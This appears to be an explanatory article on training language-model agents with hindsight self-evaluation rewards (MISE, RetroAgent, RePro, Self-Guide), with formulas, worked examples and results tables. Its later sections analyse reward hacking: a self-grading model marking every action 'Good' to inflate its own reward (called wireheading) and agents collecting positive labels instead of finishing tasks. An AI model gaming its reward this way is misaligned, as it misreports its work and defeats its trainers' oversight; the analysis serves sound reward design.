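# Hindsight self-evaluation as a reward for language-model agents

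## Agents, sparse rewards and the idea of grading in hindsight

Hindsight self-evaluation is a way of training language-model agents. A model attempts a task, then rereads the full record of the attempt and grades what it did. Training then uses these grades as reward. Researchers use this method for tasks that take many steps but return a score for only a few of them. A cooking game shows why such tasks are hard to learn.

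The game comes from First TextWorld Problems, a Microsoft competition. *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House* (Yin and May, 2019) describes the competition's 4,440 games, which are of 222 types that vary in the number of ingredients, rooms and necessary actions. The player moves around a simulated house by typing commands and reads a short description of the result after each one. The player wins by cooking a recipe from a cookbook and eating the meal.

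Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, set out the scoring for a recipe with one potato: a point each for taking the potato, chopping it, frying it, preparing the meal and eating it. Examining the cookbook earns nothing, although the opening text of the game tells the player to do it. Picking up the knife earns nothing either, although the player cannot chop without one. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, use a tomato to make the same point. Under these rules, a successful attempt at a recipe that asks only for a chopped tomato might run like this:

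| Step | Command | Points earned | Points from here to the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | examine cookbook | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | inventory (lists what the player carries: nothing yet) | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | take tomato from counter | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | take knife from table | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | chop tomato with knife | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | prepare meal | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | eat meal | 1 | 1 |

A language model that plays this game is an agent because it acts in an environment over several steps and reads an observation after each action. The model is also a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability based on what the model has read so far. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions in one attempt. The points are the environment reward, a score that comes from the task and not from the model.

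A reward is sparse when it is zero for most steps. The table hardly shows this because the attempt in it is close to the shortest possible. Trajectories in Yao and colleagues' cooking experiments averaged about 19 steps, and on a four-point recipe at least fifteen of those earn nothing. Many agent tasks have even sparser rewards. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) defines the setting for long tasks as one where the reward is 0 at every step before the last and either 0 or 1 at the last step.

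Steps 1 and 2 both scored zero, and four points followed each of them, even though reading the cookbook was necessary and checking an empty inventory wasted a turn. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later score is the credit assignment problem, and a single trajectory and its points are not enough to solve it.

Tuli and colleagues trained GATA, a text-game agent that keeps a graph of facts about the game world, on the cooking games. It had apparently learned to play without the unrewarded step of reading the cookbook, which it examined in no more than 3 of 20 test games in any setting. When the researchers removed the instructions from the game text and retrained it, its scores barely changed. On the harder of the two levels, the percentage of games in which it finished the meal was only about half the percentage of available points it earned. GATA is much smaller than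 a modern language model and was trained with a different algorithm from the ones below, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how severe it is in current agents.

### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

Reinforcement learning for language models is a loop. The training program runs the current policy on a batch of tasks and records the trajectories. It scores them. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens (the words and word-pieces the model writes) of better-scored attempts become more likely and those of worse-scored attempts less likely, and starts again with the changed policy. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the adjustment as a product of two factors:

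$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \Psi \times \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, π for the policy, a for an action and s for the situation in which the model chose it. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient on the right makes that action more likely. Ψ measures how well things went. The action becomes more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

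An agent's trajectory mixes text written by the model with text returned by the environment. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes the usual treatment, which masks the observations and computes the update over the action tokens only. Shen, Luo and colleagues' *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the environment's responses contribute nothing to the gradient because they do not depend on the model's parameters, θ.

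The raw score is a poor choice for Ψ. If every attempt at an easy recipe earns three or four points, training on raw scores makes every attempt more likely, including the clumsy ones. Algorithms therefore use an advantage, the score minus an estimate of the expected score. The two algorithms that dominate work on language models obtain that estimate in different ways.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) compares the outcome with a prediction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) estimates advantages using a learned value function, often called a critic, which predicts from the current situation how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once the new policy makes an action, say, 20 percent more likely than the old one did, making it still more likely no longer improves the objective. With that 20 percent limit, PPO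 averaged 0.82 across seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without any limit it averaged −0.39, in large part because performance collapsed on one of the tasks.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares an attempt with other attempts at the same task. Shao and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, wanted to drop the critic, which is typically about as large as the policy itself and hard to train when only the last token carries a score. They sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question and took the group's average reward as the baseline:

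$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If four attempts at the tomato recipe earn 4, 2, 1 and 1 points, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO, applied to whole trajectories instead of single answers, the emerging standard for training agents.

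In its basic form, GRPO applies that 1.63 to every token the model wrote in the best attempt, so the pointless inventory check is reinforced as much as the cookbook step. The difference should emerge over many attempts, but slowly, because skipping the cookbook will tend to lower the score and skipping the inventory check will not. When every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the gradient vanishes except for the KL term described next. A weak agent on a hard task with a single reward at the end will produce many such groups. PPO's critic can in principle tell steps apart, but it has to learn this from the same few scores, and Shen and colleagues describe it as numerically unstable when rewards are sparse or binary.

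Both algorithms usually penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. In practice, the program estimates it from the tokens the policy wrote, using the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under the policy to their probability under the reference model. PPO implementations usually subtract a multiple of this estimate from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts the penalty into the objective as a separate term. Either way, the policy gains from an odd new behaviour only if the extra reward exceeds the added penalty.

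Researchers tune the size of the multiple. Shao and colleagues used 0.04. Yao and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their models, but 0.2 for Qwen2-7B on the cooking game, because that model's training tended to diverge early at 0.1.

### Adding the model's own grades

One response to sparse reward is to spread the score backwards so that every step gets one. Yao and colleagues give each step the average of the environment's scores from that step to the end, rescaled to between −1 and 1. Applied to the tomato attempt, with each point counting as a score of 1, this rule gives the cookbook 0.14 and the inventory check 0.33. The inventory check was useless, but it scores higher because it happened later and its average covers fewer steps. The reward is no longer mostly zeros, but it contains no more information than before about which actions helped.

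That information has to come from somewhere else, and a language model may already have it. Most people who read the seven commands above would see at once that the inventory check was idle, without having played the game a thousand times. Hindsight self-evaluation bets that the model can see it too. When an attempt has ended, the training program gives the finished trajectory back to the same model under a second prompt. The first prompt asked for the next command; the second asks for a judgement of the commands already played. The model writes its grades, and the program turns them into numbers and adds them to the reward. Yao and colleagues, whose method MISE also checks the grades against the task score, write the basic objective as

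$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\, r_E(s_t, a_t) + r_P(\tau_{<t},\, a_t,\, \tau_{>t}) \,\Big]$$

The objective is to choose the parameters so that trajectories τ sampled from the policy have the highest possible average total of two rewards. The environment reward, written with an E, depends on the state of the game and the action. The process reward is given for a single step, whereas an outcome reward is given for the whole attempt. In MISE, the process reward is 1 for an action that the model grades as good and −1 for one that it grades as bad. An accurate grader would give the inventory check −1 and the other six commands 1, so steps 1 and 2 would no longer receive the same reward. Any grading mistakes would also enter the training through this reward.

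The term "hindsight generative self-evaluation", which comes from the MISE paper, packs three separate properties into one name.

Hindsight refers to the last argument of the process reward, the part of the trajectory that comes after the action. PPO's critic also assesses individual steps, but only from what had happened by then. The evaluator, which is whatever produces the grade, also has access to what happened afterward. A game transcript in *LeDeepChef* (Adolphs and Hofmann, 2019) illustrates the difference. The recipe calls for slicing and frying a red hot pepper, but the pepper on the counter is already sliced and fried. A player who misses that detail and follows the recipe burns the pepper and loses. Frying seems sensible to that player until the next observation reveals the mistake. The agent never sees later steps when it chooses an action, and they affect it only through the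 reward during training.

Generative means that the model writes its verdict as text, just as it writes commands. In MISE, the verdict is the word "Good" or "Bad" after each action. The classic reward model in Lambert's textbook instead has an extra output layer that produces a single number, and it is trained on comparisons between answers. Any model that follows instructions can attempt a written verdict without that layer or training. However, a program has to extract the word from the text, and the model may not write anything the program can use.

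In self-evaluation, the evaluator shares the policy's weights, so an update meant to improve the agent's actions can also change how it grades them. In the standard setup for learning from human feedback, by contrast, Shen and colleagues list the reward model as a separate component that stays fixed while the policy changes.

### Where the idea came from

Earlier work developed the parts of hindsight self-evaluation separately. Hindsight experience replay, published by Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2017, relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever goal it reached, but no one writes a grade. In 2023, Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion had a language-model agent write down what went wrong in an attempt and read the note before trying again. The notes were added to the prompt, and the model's weights didn't change. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza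 and Abbeel, 2023) did change the weights, by fine-tuning models on answers labelled with words such as "Good" and "Bad". It didn't use reinforcement learning, and the labels were based on human ratings. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, which judged their own answers to instructions and trained on those judgements instead of human ratings.

The methods for agents appeared in March and April 2026. *RetroAgent* (March 2026) adds a reward that the agent derives from reflecting on its finished attempt, and gives every step the same amount. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (March 2026) shows the model the successful outcome and then uses it as a critic of its own actions. MISE (April 2026) grades each action. Yao and colleagues describe MISE as the first use of hindsight self-evaluation in language-model agent tasks, which is hard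 to reconcile with *RetroAgent* unless "self-evaluation" means only step-by-step grades.

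## What the model sees and writes when it grades a finished attempt

MISE, *RetroAgent* and RePro all use a second prompt to have the model grade its finished attempt, but they differ in what the model sees and writes. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduced RePro in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*.

### From actor to observer

While the agent plays MISE's cooking game, its prompt describes it as "a hungry agent" in search of the most delicious meal possible. The prompt lists twenty forms of command and tells it to reply with only the next command. After the attempt, the same model receives a prompt that describes it as "a highly intelligent and analytical observer" of an agent preparing a meal. The record of the attempt follows in numbered rounds. Round 0 contains the opening observation, and each later round contains one action and the observation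 that followed.

The model replies with one line per action, repeating the action and grading it "Good" or "Bad". An accurate reply to the tomato attempt would begin "Action 1 (examine cookbook): Good" and then "Action 2 (inventory): Bad". Yao and colleagues define "Good" as strategically sound and helpful for preparing the meal efficiently, and "Bad" as inefficient, redundant or counterproductive. A wasted turn therefore gets the same grade as burning the pepper. The prompt has no field for the score, so the model has to work out from the observations whether the agent finished the meal.

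The prompt also forbids explanations. This keeps the output short, but the model has to judge the first action before writing any reasoning. Even with such short replies, training took about 48 hours with MISE, compared with 28 hours with plain PPO.

*RePro* and *RetroAgent* both ask the model to reason before it grades the attempt. In *RePro*, the model then writes a list of whole numbers from 0 to 100, one per step, each estimating how much of the task was complete at that point. In *RetroAgent*, it writes a structured record containing a list of subtasks marked completed or incomplete, a verdict on whether the whole attempt succeeded, and one or two short lessons for future attempts. For a shopping task, the subtasks are searching, filtering, selecting and buying, and the estimated share completed becomes the attempt's score, between 0 and 1. The criteria can be generous, as in the puzzle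 game Minesweeper, where any attempt at deduction counts as a completed subtask even if the deduction was wrong.

The prompts also differ in whether they present the attempt as the model's own. MISE's prompt to its observer refers to "the agent", while RePro's says "You have just completed a task". *RetroAgent* does both, first casting the model as an expert evaluator and then telling it that the attempt was its own. A model might well grade its own work more leniently than another agent's, but none of the experiments below compares the two framings.

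The record of a long attempt may not fit in the prompt. Yao and colleagues cap attempts at 20 steps and, to save memory, keep only the most recent 10 rounds of conversation, or fewer if the prompt would otherwise reach 1,280 tokens during training. If those limits also apply to the observer prompt, the evaluator of a typical 19-step attempt doesn't see the first half, when a sensible player would read the cookbook. *RetroAgent* allows prompts of up to 16,384 tokens.

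### Reading the reply

A program then has to find the grades in the text, and small models don't always write them in a form it can use. Yao and colleagues measured this on 44 attempts containing 764 actions, which they had labelled by hand as useful or not. Their program could extract grades in 79.55 percent of cases from LLaMA3-8B, their main model, with 8 billion parameters. That would be 35 of the 44 attempts. For OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, the figure was 97.73 percent, or 43 attempts.

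The grades can be readable and still be wrong. Before any training, LLaMA3-8B's grades matched the human labels for 67 percent of actions. GPT-4o's matched for 85 percent, and random guessing would match for 50 percent. LLaMA3-8B's mistakes might cancel out over many attempts if they are random, but if they favour a particular action, training will reinforce that action.

To handle malformed replies, Ma and colleagues' program looks for a marked field with at least one readable number. It changes numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 100 to 100. It drops extra numbers, and if there are too few, it repeats the last one until every step has a value. A reply with a valid field receives a reward of 0.1, and any other reply receives -0.1.

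These rules keep training going, but they let some faulty output through, and the check doesn't cover the reasoning. A model that writes a single "50" for a ten-step attempt passes, and every step gets the same estimate. A model that skips one number in the middle of the list also passes, but every later estimate is assigned to the wrong step.

Smaller models could not produce the format without help. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned their agents on successful attempts to which a larger model, DeepSeek-V4, had added hindsight estimates. Without this warm-up, training was unstable for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not for the 7-billion-parameter model. The warm-up taught little beyond the format. After it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model formatted its estimates almost perfectly but completed none of its shopping tasks. The method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon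 LLM Agents* avoids the parsing problem because it needs no written grade.

### How much the evaluator knows

All three methods show the evaluator the whole attempt. Some also state how it ended, and one adds a second attempt for comparison.

| Method | What the evaluator reads | What it writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MISE | the attempt | "Good" or "Bad" for each action |
| RePro | the attempt, the agent's own estimates from along the way, and the outcome | brief reasoning, then a percentage for each step |
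| *RetroAgent*, untrained reflection | the attempt, the outcome, and an earlier attempt with the opposite outcome | subtasks, success verdict, lessons |
| *RetroAgent*, trained reflection | the attempt | subtasks, success verdict, lessons |

Knowing the outcome prevents the model from making the serious mistake of praising a plausible-looking attempt that failed, but it also makes it easier for the model to answer without judging the steps. RePro's sample prompt shows a four-step purchase of a wireless mouse, with the agent's estimates of 10, 35, 70 and 90 percent beside the steps and a line stating that the attempt succeeded. Under the prompt's guidelines, the first value should be near 0, the last should be near 100 after a success, and values should generally not fall. The model can meet all of these guidelines by raising its values evenly from 0 to 100.

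On successful attempts, the trained models' estimates rose almost in a straight line with the step number. A linear fit explained on average 95 percent of the variation in the 3-billion-parameter model's estimates and 97 percent in the 7-billion one's. Such estimates add little to a count of the steps, though steady progress may be the right answer for a short purchase. Estimates for failed attempts were less regular. They fell by more than ten points at some step in 31 percent of the smaller model's failed attempts and 20 percent of the larger model's, which almost never happened in successful ones. If the grades single out particular steps, they probably do so mostly in failed attempts.

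*RetroAgent* adds a contrasting attempt, a technique called pairwise induction. The training program looks for an earlier attempt with the opposite outcome and places it in the prompt beside the new one. For example, the model might see a failed purchase next to a successful one and can look for where they diverge. Single induction omits the second attempt but still gives the model the outcome, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the contrast.

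To make that comparison, the researchers sampled 800 reflections the agent wrote while training on WebShop, a simulated online shop where it must find and buy a product that fits a written request. GPT-4o then judged the lessons in those reflections. A lesson counted as a hallucination if it mentioned events that were not in the trajectory.

| | Single induction | Pairwise induction |
| --- | --- | --- |
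| Hallucinated lessons, failed attempts | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Hallucinated lessons, successful attempts | 15.1% | 11.9% |
| Lessons of high estimated usefulness, failed attempts | 12.9% | 20.1% |
| Lessons of high estimated usefulness, successful attempts | 12.2% | 17.6% |

The contrast helped most with failures, where it cut hallucinations by more than half. It also improved the numerical scores. When the model read only one attempt, it scored many partly successful attempts close to zero, much like complete failures, but reading two let it distinguish partial success from complete failure. GPT-4o was again the standard of accuracy, so these results show agreement with a stronger model rather than with the facts of the task.

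The effect on the agent's shopping was smaller. Plain GRPO reached a success rate of 66.9 percent. Adding lessons from single induction to the agent's prompts raised it to 70.3 percent, and lessons from pairwise induction raised it to 72.9 percent. The 2.6-point difference between the two kinds of lesson is not much larger than the standard deviations across runs, which were 2.1 and 1.6 points.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the reflection as well as the actions. In that version, the prompt omits the outcome and includes the instruction "Determine Success Yourself", because training rewards the model for a correct verdict. Showing the model a second attempt alongside the first produced the most accurate verdicts of any version, but the agent succeeded on only 77.1 percent of shopping tasks, compared with 82.3 percent when it reflected on one attempt at a time.

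*RetroAgent* attributes this to a shortcut in which the model infers the outcome from differences between the attempts without learning to evaluate either. The shortcut would be especially easy if the second attempt always had the opposite outcome, as in the untrained version, because a model that recognised one success could infer that the other attempt had failed. The accuracy figure also covers a different judgement from the one used to train the agent. It measures verdicts of success or failure, while the reward for acting uses the share of completed subtasks, so more accurate verdicts need not mean more accurate scores for partial progress.

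### Whether hindsight makes a difference

The model could assess its progress as it goes instead of waiting until the end, which would be simpler and might help it choose its next action. Ma and colleagues tested this in a pilot study before they designed RePro. They ran DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.1, without further training, on 256 shopping tasks from WebShop.

In the baseline, the model only chose actions. In the "direct" condition, before each action, the model made a separate call in which it used the attempt so far to estimate its progress as a percentage and give a short reason. The program then added the estimate to the prompt for the next action.

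In the third condition, the model received examples of progress estimates written in hindsight. Each model first made 100 attempts at separate training tasks, and the researchers kept the successful ones, 30 for DeepSeek and 32 for GPT-5.1. The same model then saw each complete attempt and its final reward, and annotated every observation with a progress percentage and a reason. During the test, each request for a progress estimate came with two of these annotated attempts, which the model could imitate when estimating its progress partway through a task.

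A control condition used the same examples with random percentages and made-up reasons.

| Condition | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No progress estimate | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Direct estimate | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Estimate guided by hindsight examples | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| Estimate guided by randomly annotated examples | 57.8% | 45.3% |

Direct estimates lowered success. In one case, the model mistook a colour the shop offered for one it had already selected, and estimated its progress at 80 percent. When given hindsight examples, the same model at the same point described the colour as available and estimated its progress at 45 percent. Random numbers used in place of the direct estimates also lowered success, even though the model had written a reason to fit each one. Some of the harm may therefore come from having any unreliable estimate in the prompt.

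Hindsight examples raised success by 2.2 points for DeepSeek and 4.5 for GPT-5.1. Randomly annotated examples, used as a control, also raised it by 0.4 and 2.5 points, perhaps because they still showed the model what successful shopping looks like. That leaves gains of 1.8 and 2.0 points from the content of the annotations, or about five of the 256 tasks for each model. A success rate measured on 256 tasks has a sampling error of about 3 points. Using the same tasks in every condition and running two random seeds make the comparison more precise, but a difference of five tasks could still be due to chance.

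Tests on smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, also before training, gave mixed results. Hindsight examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 14.1 to 23.8 percent, while random annotations lowered it to 12.5 percent. But hindsight examples lowered the 3-billion model's rate from 12.5 to 10.6 percent, while random annotations raised it to 16.0 percent. The 1.5-billion model improved with both, from 0.4 percent to 5.1 percent with hindsight examples and 2.0 percent with random annotations.

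The pilot also lacks a control that isolates the effect of hindsight. Its random annotations are nonsense, so beating them shows only that sensible annotations are better than nonsense. The researchers would have needed to compare the hindsight annotations with ones the model made step by step, without seeing later steps, to show that knowing the outcome improved them. The direct and guided conditions also differed in the context the model used. A direct estimate drew on all the earlier messages, including previous estimates, so one mistake could lead to another, while a guided estimate drew only on the task, the current page and the examples.

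### Grading during the attempt

The strongest evidence that grades can be useful without hindsight comes from Self-Guide, a method in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The agent grades its latest step before choosing the next one. It sees the task and the attempt so far, then writes a reason on one line and a label on the next. The label is positive for a step that makes progress or gathers information needed later, negative for one that wastes time or does harm, and neutral for anything in between.

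Each label has two uses. The program inserts it, with its reason, into the prompt for the next action, where it serves as advice. The program also converts it into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. The total reward for an attempt is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_E + \lambda\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T)$$

The first term is the environment reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the sum in brackets adds the label rewards ℓ for all T steps. The weight λ depends on the stage of training. The model labels each step separately, but GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. Training can therefore reward a promising failure more than a hopeless one, but it can't reward a good step more than a bad one within the same attempt.

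The sum can outweigh the task itself. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, an attempt may run to 50 steps. Fifty positive labels would be worth 5 points at full weight, five times the reward for success. Wang and colleagues limit this danger with a trust schedule, which changes λ in four phases over 100 training steps:

- Until step 40, λ is 0. The labels serve only as advice, and the agent learns to write and use them from the environment reward alone.
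- From step 40 to step 50, λ rises steadily to 1.
- From step 50 to step 70, it stays at 1.
- From step 70 to step 80, it falls back towards 0.

Self-Guide withdraws the reward from its labels at the end because it could otherwise pull the final policy away from the real task. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a bonus that avoids this problem. It equals the change in some function of the state, so an agent that returns to its starting state gains nothing overall, and the best policy without the bonus remains the best policy with it. Self-Guide's labels lack this property because ten steps with positive labels earn a full point wherever they lead. An agent could therefore learn to collect positive labels instead of finishing the task.

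Wang and colleagues compared plain GRPO with two versions of their method, one that used the labels only as advice and one that also used them as reward. ScienceWorld, the third set of tasks, simulates school science experiments. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | Task | GRPO | With advice | With advice and reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ALFWorld | 72.7 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
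| | ScienceWorld | 42.6 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| | WebShop | 32.0 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| | ScienceWorld | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| | WebShop | 71.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 83.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| | ScienceWorld | 64.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| | WebShop | 65.6 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The full method beat GRPO in all nine comparisons, by about 12 points on average. Advice alone accounts for roughly 8 of those points and the reward for the other 4. Hindsight grading cannot provide the larger gain from advice, because it happens after the attempt is over. The full method also improved on DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raising Qwen3-1.7B from 72.2 to 78.1 percent on WebShop.

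The reward schedule mattered a lot. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, using the labels as reward at full weight from the start gave a success rate of 39.7 percent, compared with 49.2 percent from advice alone. Starting the reward at step 15 or 25 also did worse than starting at step 40. Keeping the reward to the end gave 53.2 percent, compared with 56.3 percent for the full schedule, which withdraws it earlier.

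The labels improved during training. To show this, the researchers froze the acting model at step 40 and gave it advice from evaluators saved at different steps. It succeeded on 18 percent of WebShop tasks with the evaluator from step 10, 25 percent with the one from step 40, and 27 percent with the one from step 80.

The researchers tried to supply good labels by training a small model to write them before reinforcement learning, but the approach failed. The small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote labels partway through ALFWorld attempts, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored them in hindsight after reading the complete attempts. Training on those scores improved the small model's labelling of the recorded attempts. But when the researchers used the labels as reward in later reinforcement learning, training became unstable, and when they used them as advice, the gains didn't last. They blame the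 fixed set of recorded attempts, which looked less and less like what the agent was doing as it learned.

### What timing changes

The pilot and Self-Guide appear to conflict. In the pilot, judging progress mid-task made DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 worse at shopping, but the same kind of advice improved all three Qwen models that Wang and colleagues tested, even before training. Qwen3-4B rose from 11.3 to 17.6 percent on WebShop and from 20.3 to 58.6 percent on ALFWorld.

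The two studies tested different judgments, however. Estimating what share of a task is complete requires knowing what remains, which an agent partway through doesn't know. Deciding whether the last step helped is easier, because Self-Guide's evaluator can already read the observation that followed, which gives it one step of hindsight.

The weaker models also made cruder mistakes that advice could correct. Among failed ALFWorld attempts, advice cut the share with repetitive loops from 90 to 38.5 percent. Among failed WebShop attempts, it cut the share with premature purchases from 69 to 22 percent, but the share in which the agent kept repeating the same search rose from 17.5 to 68 percent. The advice discouraged hasty purchases but did not help the agent find the right product. A stronger model that seldom loops or buys too early has less to gain from such warnings and may be more easily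 misled by a wrong estimate.

Training can also change the effect of mid-task estimates. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with prompts that included a request for progress estimates, but did not reward the estimates. On WebShop, average success was 3 to 7 points higher than without the request, but on ALFWorld the 1.5-billion-parameter model did 6 points worse.

Judgements made early in training look most dangerous when they are used as reward. An agent can learn to disregard bad advice, but the training algorithm pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward. Self-Guide's results fit this. Its labels were useful as advice from the first training step, but using them as reward at that stage gave worse results than using them only as advice. A hindsight evaluator has more information from the start, so its grades should be safer to use early, though they are still subject to the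 weaknesses of the model that writes them.

Ma and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they used the agent's mid-task estimates as the reward for each step. Average success on WebShop was between 70 and 71 percent for all three model sizes. RePro, which derives its progress reward from hindsight estimates, reached 76, 80 and 80 percent. On ALFWorld, the smallest model succeeded 66 percent of the time with mid-task estimates as the reward, 78 percent with no progress reward, and 96 percent with RePro. These gains can't be attributed to hindsight alone, because RePro also included the warm-up and several further reward terms. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the two methods differed by less than a point, at 96.6 and 97.5 percent.

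## Marking each action good or bad, with a check against the task score

In each round of MISE training, the model plays a game to the end, then reads the record and marks each of its actions "Good" or "Bad". A program converts the marks into rewards and checks the number of "Good" marks against the points the game awarded. PPO then updates the weights, which the model uses for both playing and evaluating.

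### The three rewards

The environment reward, r_E, is the rescaled average of the scores from a step to the end of the attempt. In the tomato attempt, it was 0.14 for reading the cookbook and 0.33 for the idle inventory check. WebShop gives no points before the purchase, so Yao and colleagues use a variant of r_E there that does not need intermediate points.

The process reward, r_P, is 1 for an action marked "Good" and −1 for one marked "Bad". If the model correctly marks reading the cookbook "Good" and checking the inventory "Bad", and the two rewards count equally, their totals become 1.14 and −0.67, so reading the cookbook ranks higher. If the model wrongly marks the inventory check "Good", the check's total is 1.33, and training reinforces it more than reading the cookbook.

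The calibration reward, r_C, is a single number for the whole set of marks:

$$r_C = 2 \times \text{clip}\big(1.2 - 2\,|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{self}}|,\; 0,\; 1\big) - 1$$

Here p_real is the task completion rate, from 0 to 1, and p_self is the share of actions that the model marked good. The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If the two rates are within 0.1 of each other, r_C is 1. Beyond that, r_C falls by 0.4 for every further 0.1 of difference until it reaches −1 at a gap of 0.6, and it stays at −1 for larger gaps. Yao and colleagues included the tolerance of 0.1 because they expect the two rates to differ somewhat.

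Their printed formula for p_self contains an error. It averages the r_P values, which are 1 and −1, so the result can be negative, although they state that p_self lies between 0 and 1. The appendix shows that they meant the share of actions marked good, since it compares the completion rate with the "positive self-evaluation rate". For example, if a model marks two of five actions good in an attempt with a task score of 0.4, the share is 0.4 and r_C is 1, whereas the printed formula gives −0.2 and an r_C of −1.

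In outline, the combined objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(w_E\, r_E + w_P\, r_P\big) + r_C\Big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the two w's are weights and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. Yao and colleagues describe the shape of r_C as heuristic; their mathematical analysis of MISE mainly concerns r_P.

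### A worked example

Suppose an attempt has five actions and a task score of 0.4. The table shows what the model would earn for each possible number of good marks, with r_P at half weight. It leaves out r_E, which is already fixed when the grading starts.

| Actions marked good | Share marked good | r_C | Sum of r_P | r_C plus half the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −5 | −2.7 |
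| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −3 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 5 | 1.5 |

r_C is highest with two good marks, the number that matches the task score. The total in the last column is highest when every action is marked good, even though r_C is then at its minimum. This is because changing one mark from bad to good adds 1 to the half-weighted sum and lowers the calibration term by at most 0.8.

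Longer attempts make this worse, because the sum of r_P grows with the number of actions while the calibration reward can vary by at most 2. On a 19-step attempt, the half-weighted sum ranges from −9.5 to 9.5. If that attempt scored zero, the weight on r_P would have to fall from a half to about a twentieth before marking every action bad earned as much reward as marking every action good.

r_C can constrain the grades only if r_P is not applied to the words "Good" and "Bad" themselves. Otherwise, the model can raise its own reward by writing "Good" more often, which is a simple form of wireheading.

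### Which reward trains which words

Because the commands and the marks are replies to different prompts, a training program can reward them separately. MISE would most naturally give r_E and r_P to the tokens of each command and r_C to the tokens of the marks. Two good marks would then be the best answer in the example above, and the model could increase r_P only by choosing actions that it would later mark good.

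Yao and colleagues probably did something like this. They write that r_C calibrates the self-evaluation and does not directly optimise the choice of actions. But they do not state that the marks are shielded from r_P, or how they spread r_C over the tokens of the grading reply. If someone reimplemented MISE from the combined objective alone and applied the whole sum to everything the model wrote, the model would earn the most reward by marking every action good.

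Their results offer some indirect evidence. When they trained without r_C, the share of good marks rose to as much as 60 percent. That is too high for how well the agent was playing, but well below the 100 percent that directly rewarding good marks would encourage. The shared weights alone could cause a rise of that size.

Two later methods avoid the difficulty by never paying for a favourable verdict. Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, trained agents to write database queries, read the results and then state whether the answer was correct. The agent earns 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus of 0.1 if its verdict matches the outcome:

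| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is correct | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.0 | 0.1 |

An honest verdict earns the agent a higher reward whether the task succeeds or fails. The program can safely apply this reward to all of the agent's tokens at once, as GRPO does. After two-thirds of the training steps, the bonus drops to zero, leaving only the reward for correct answers.

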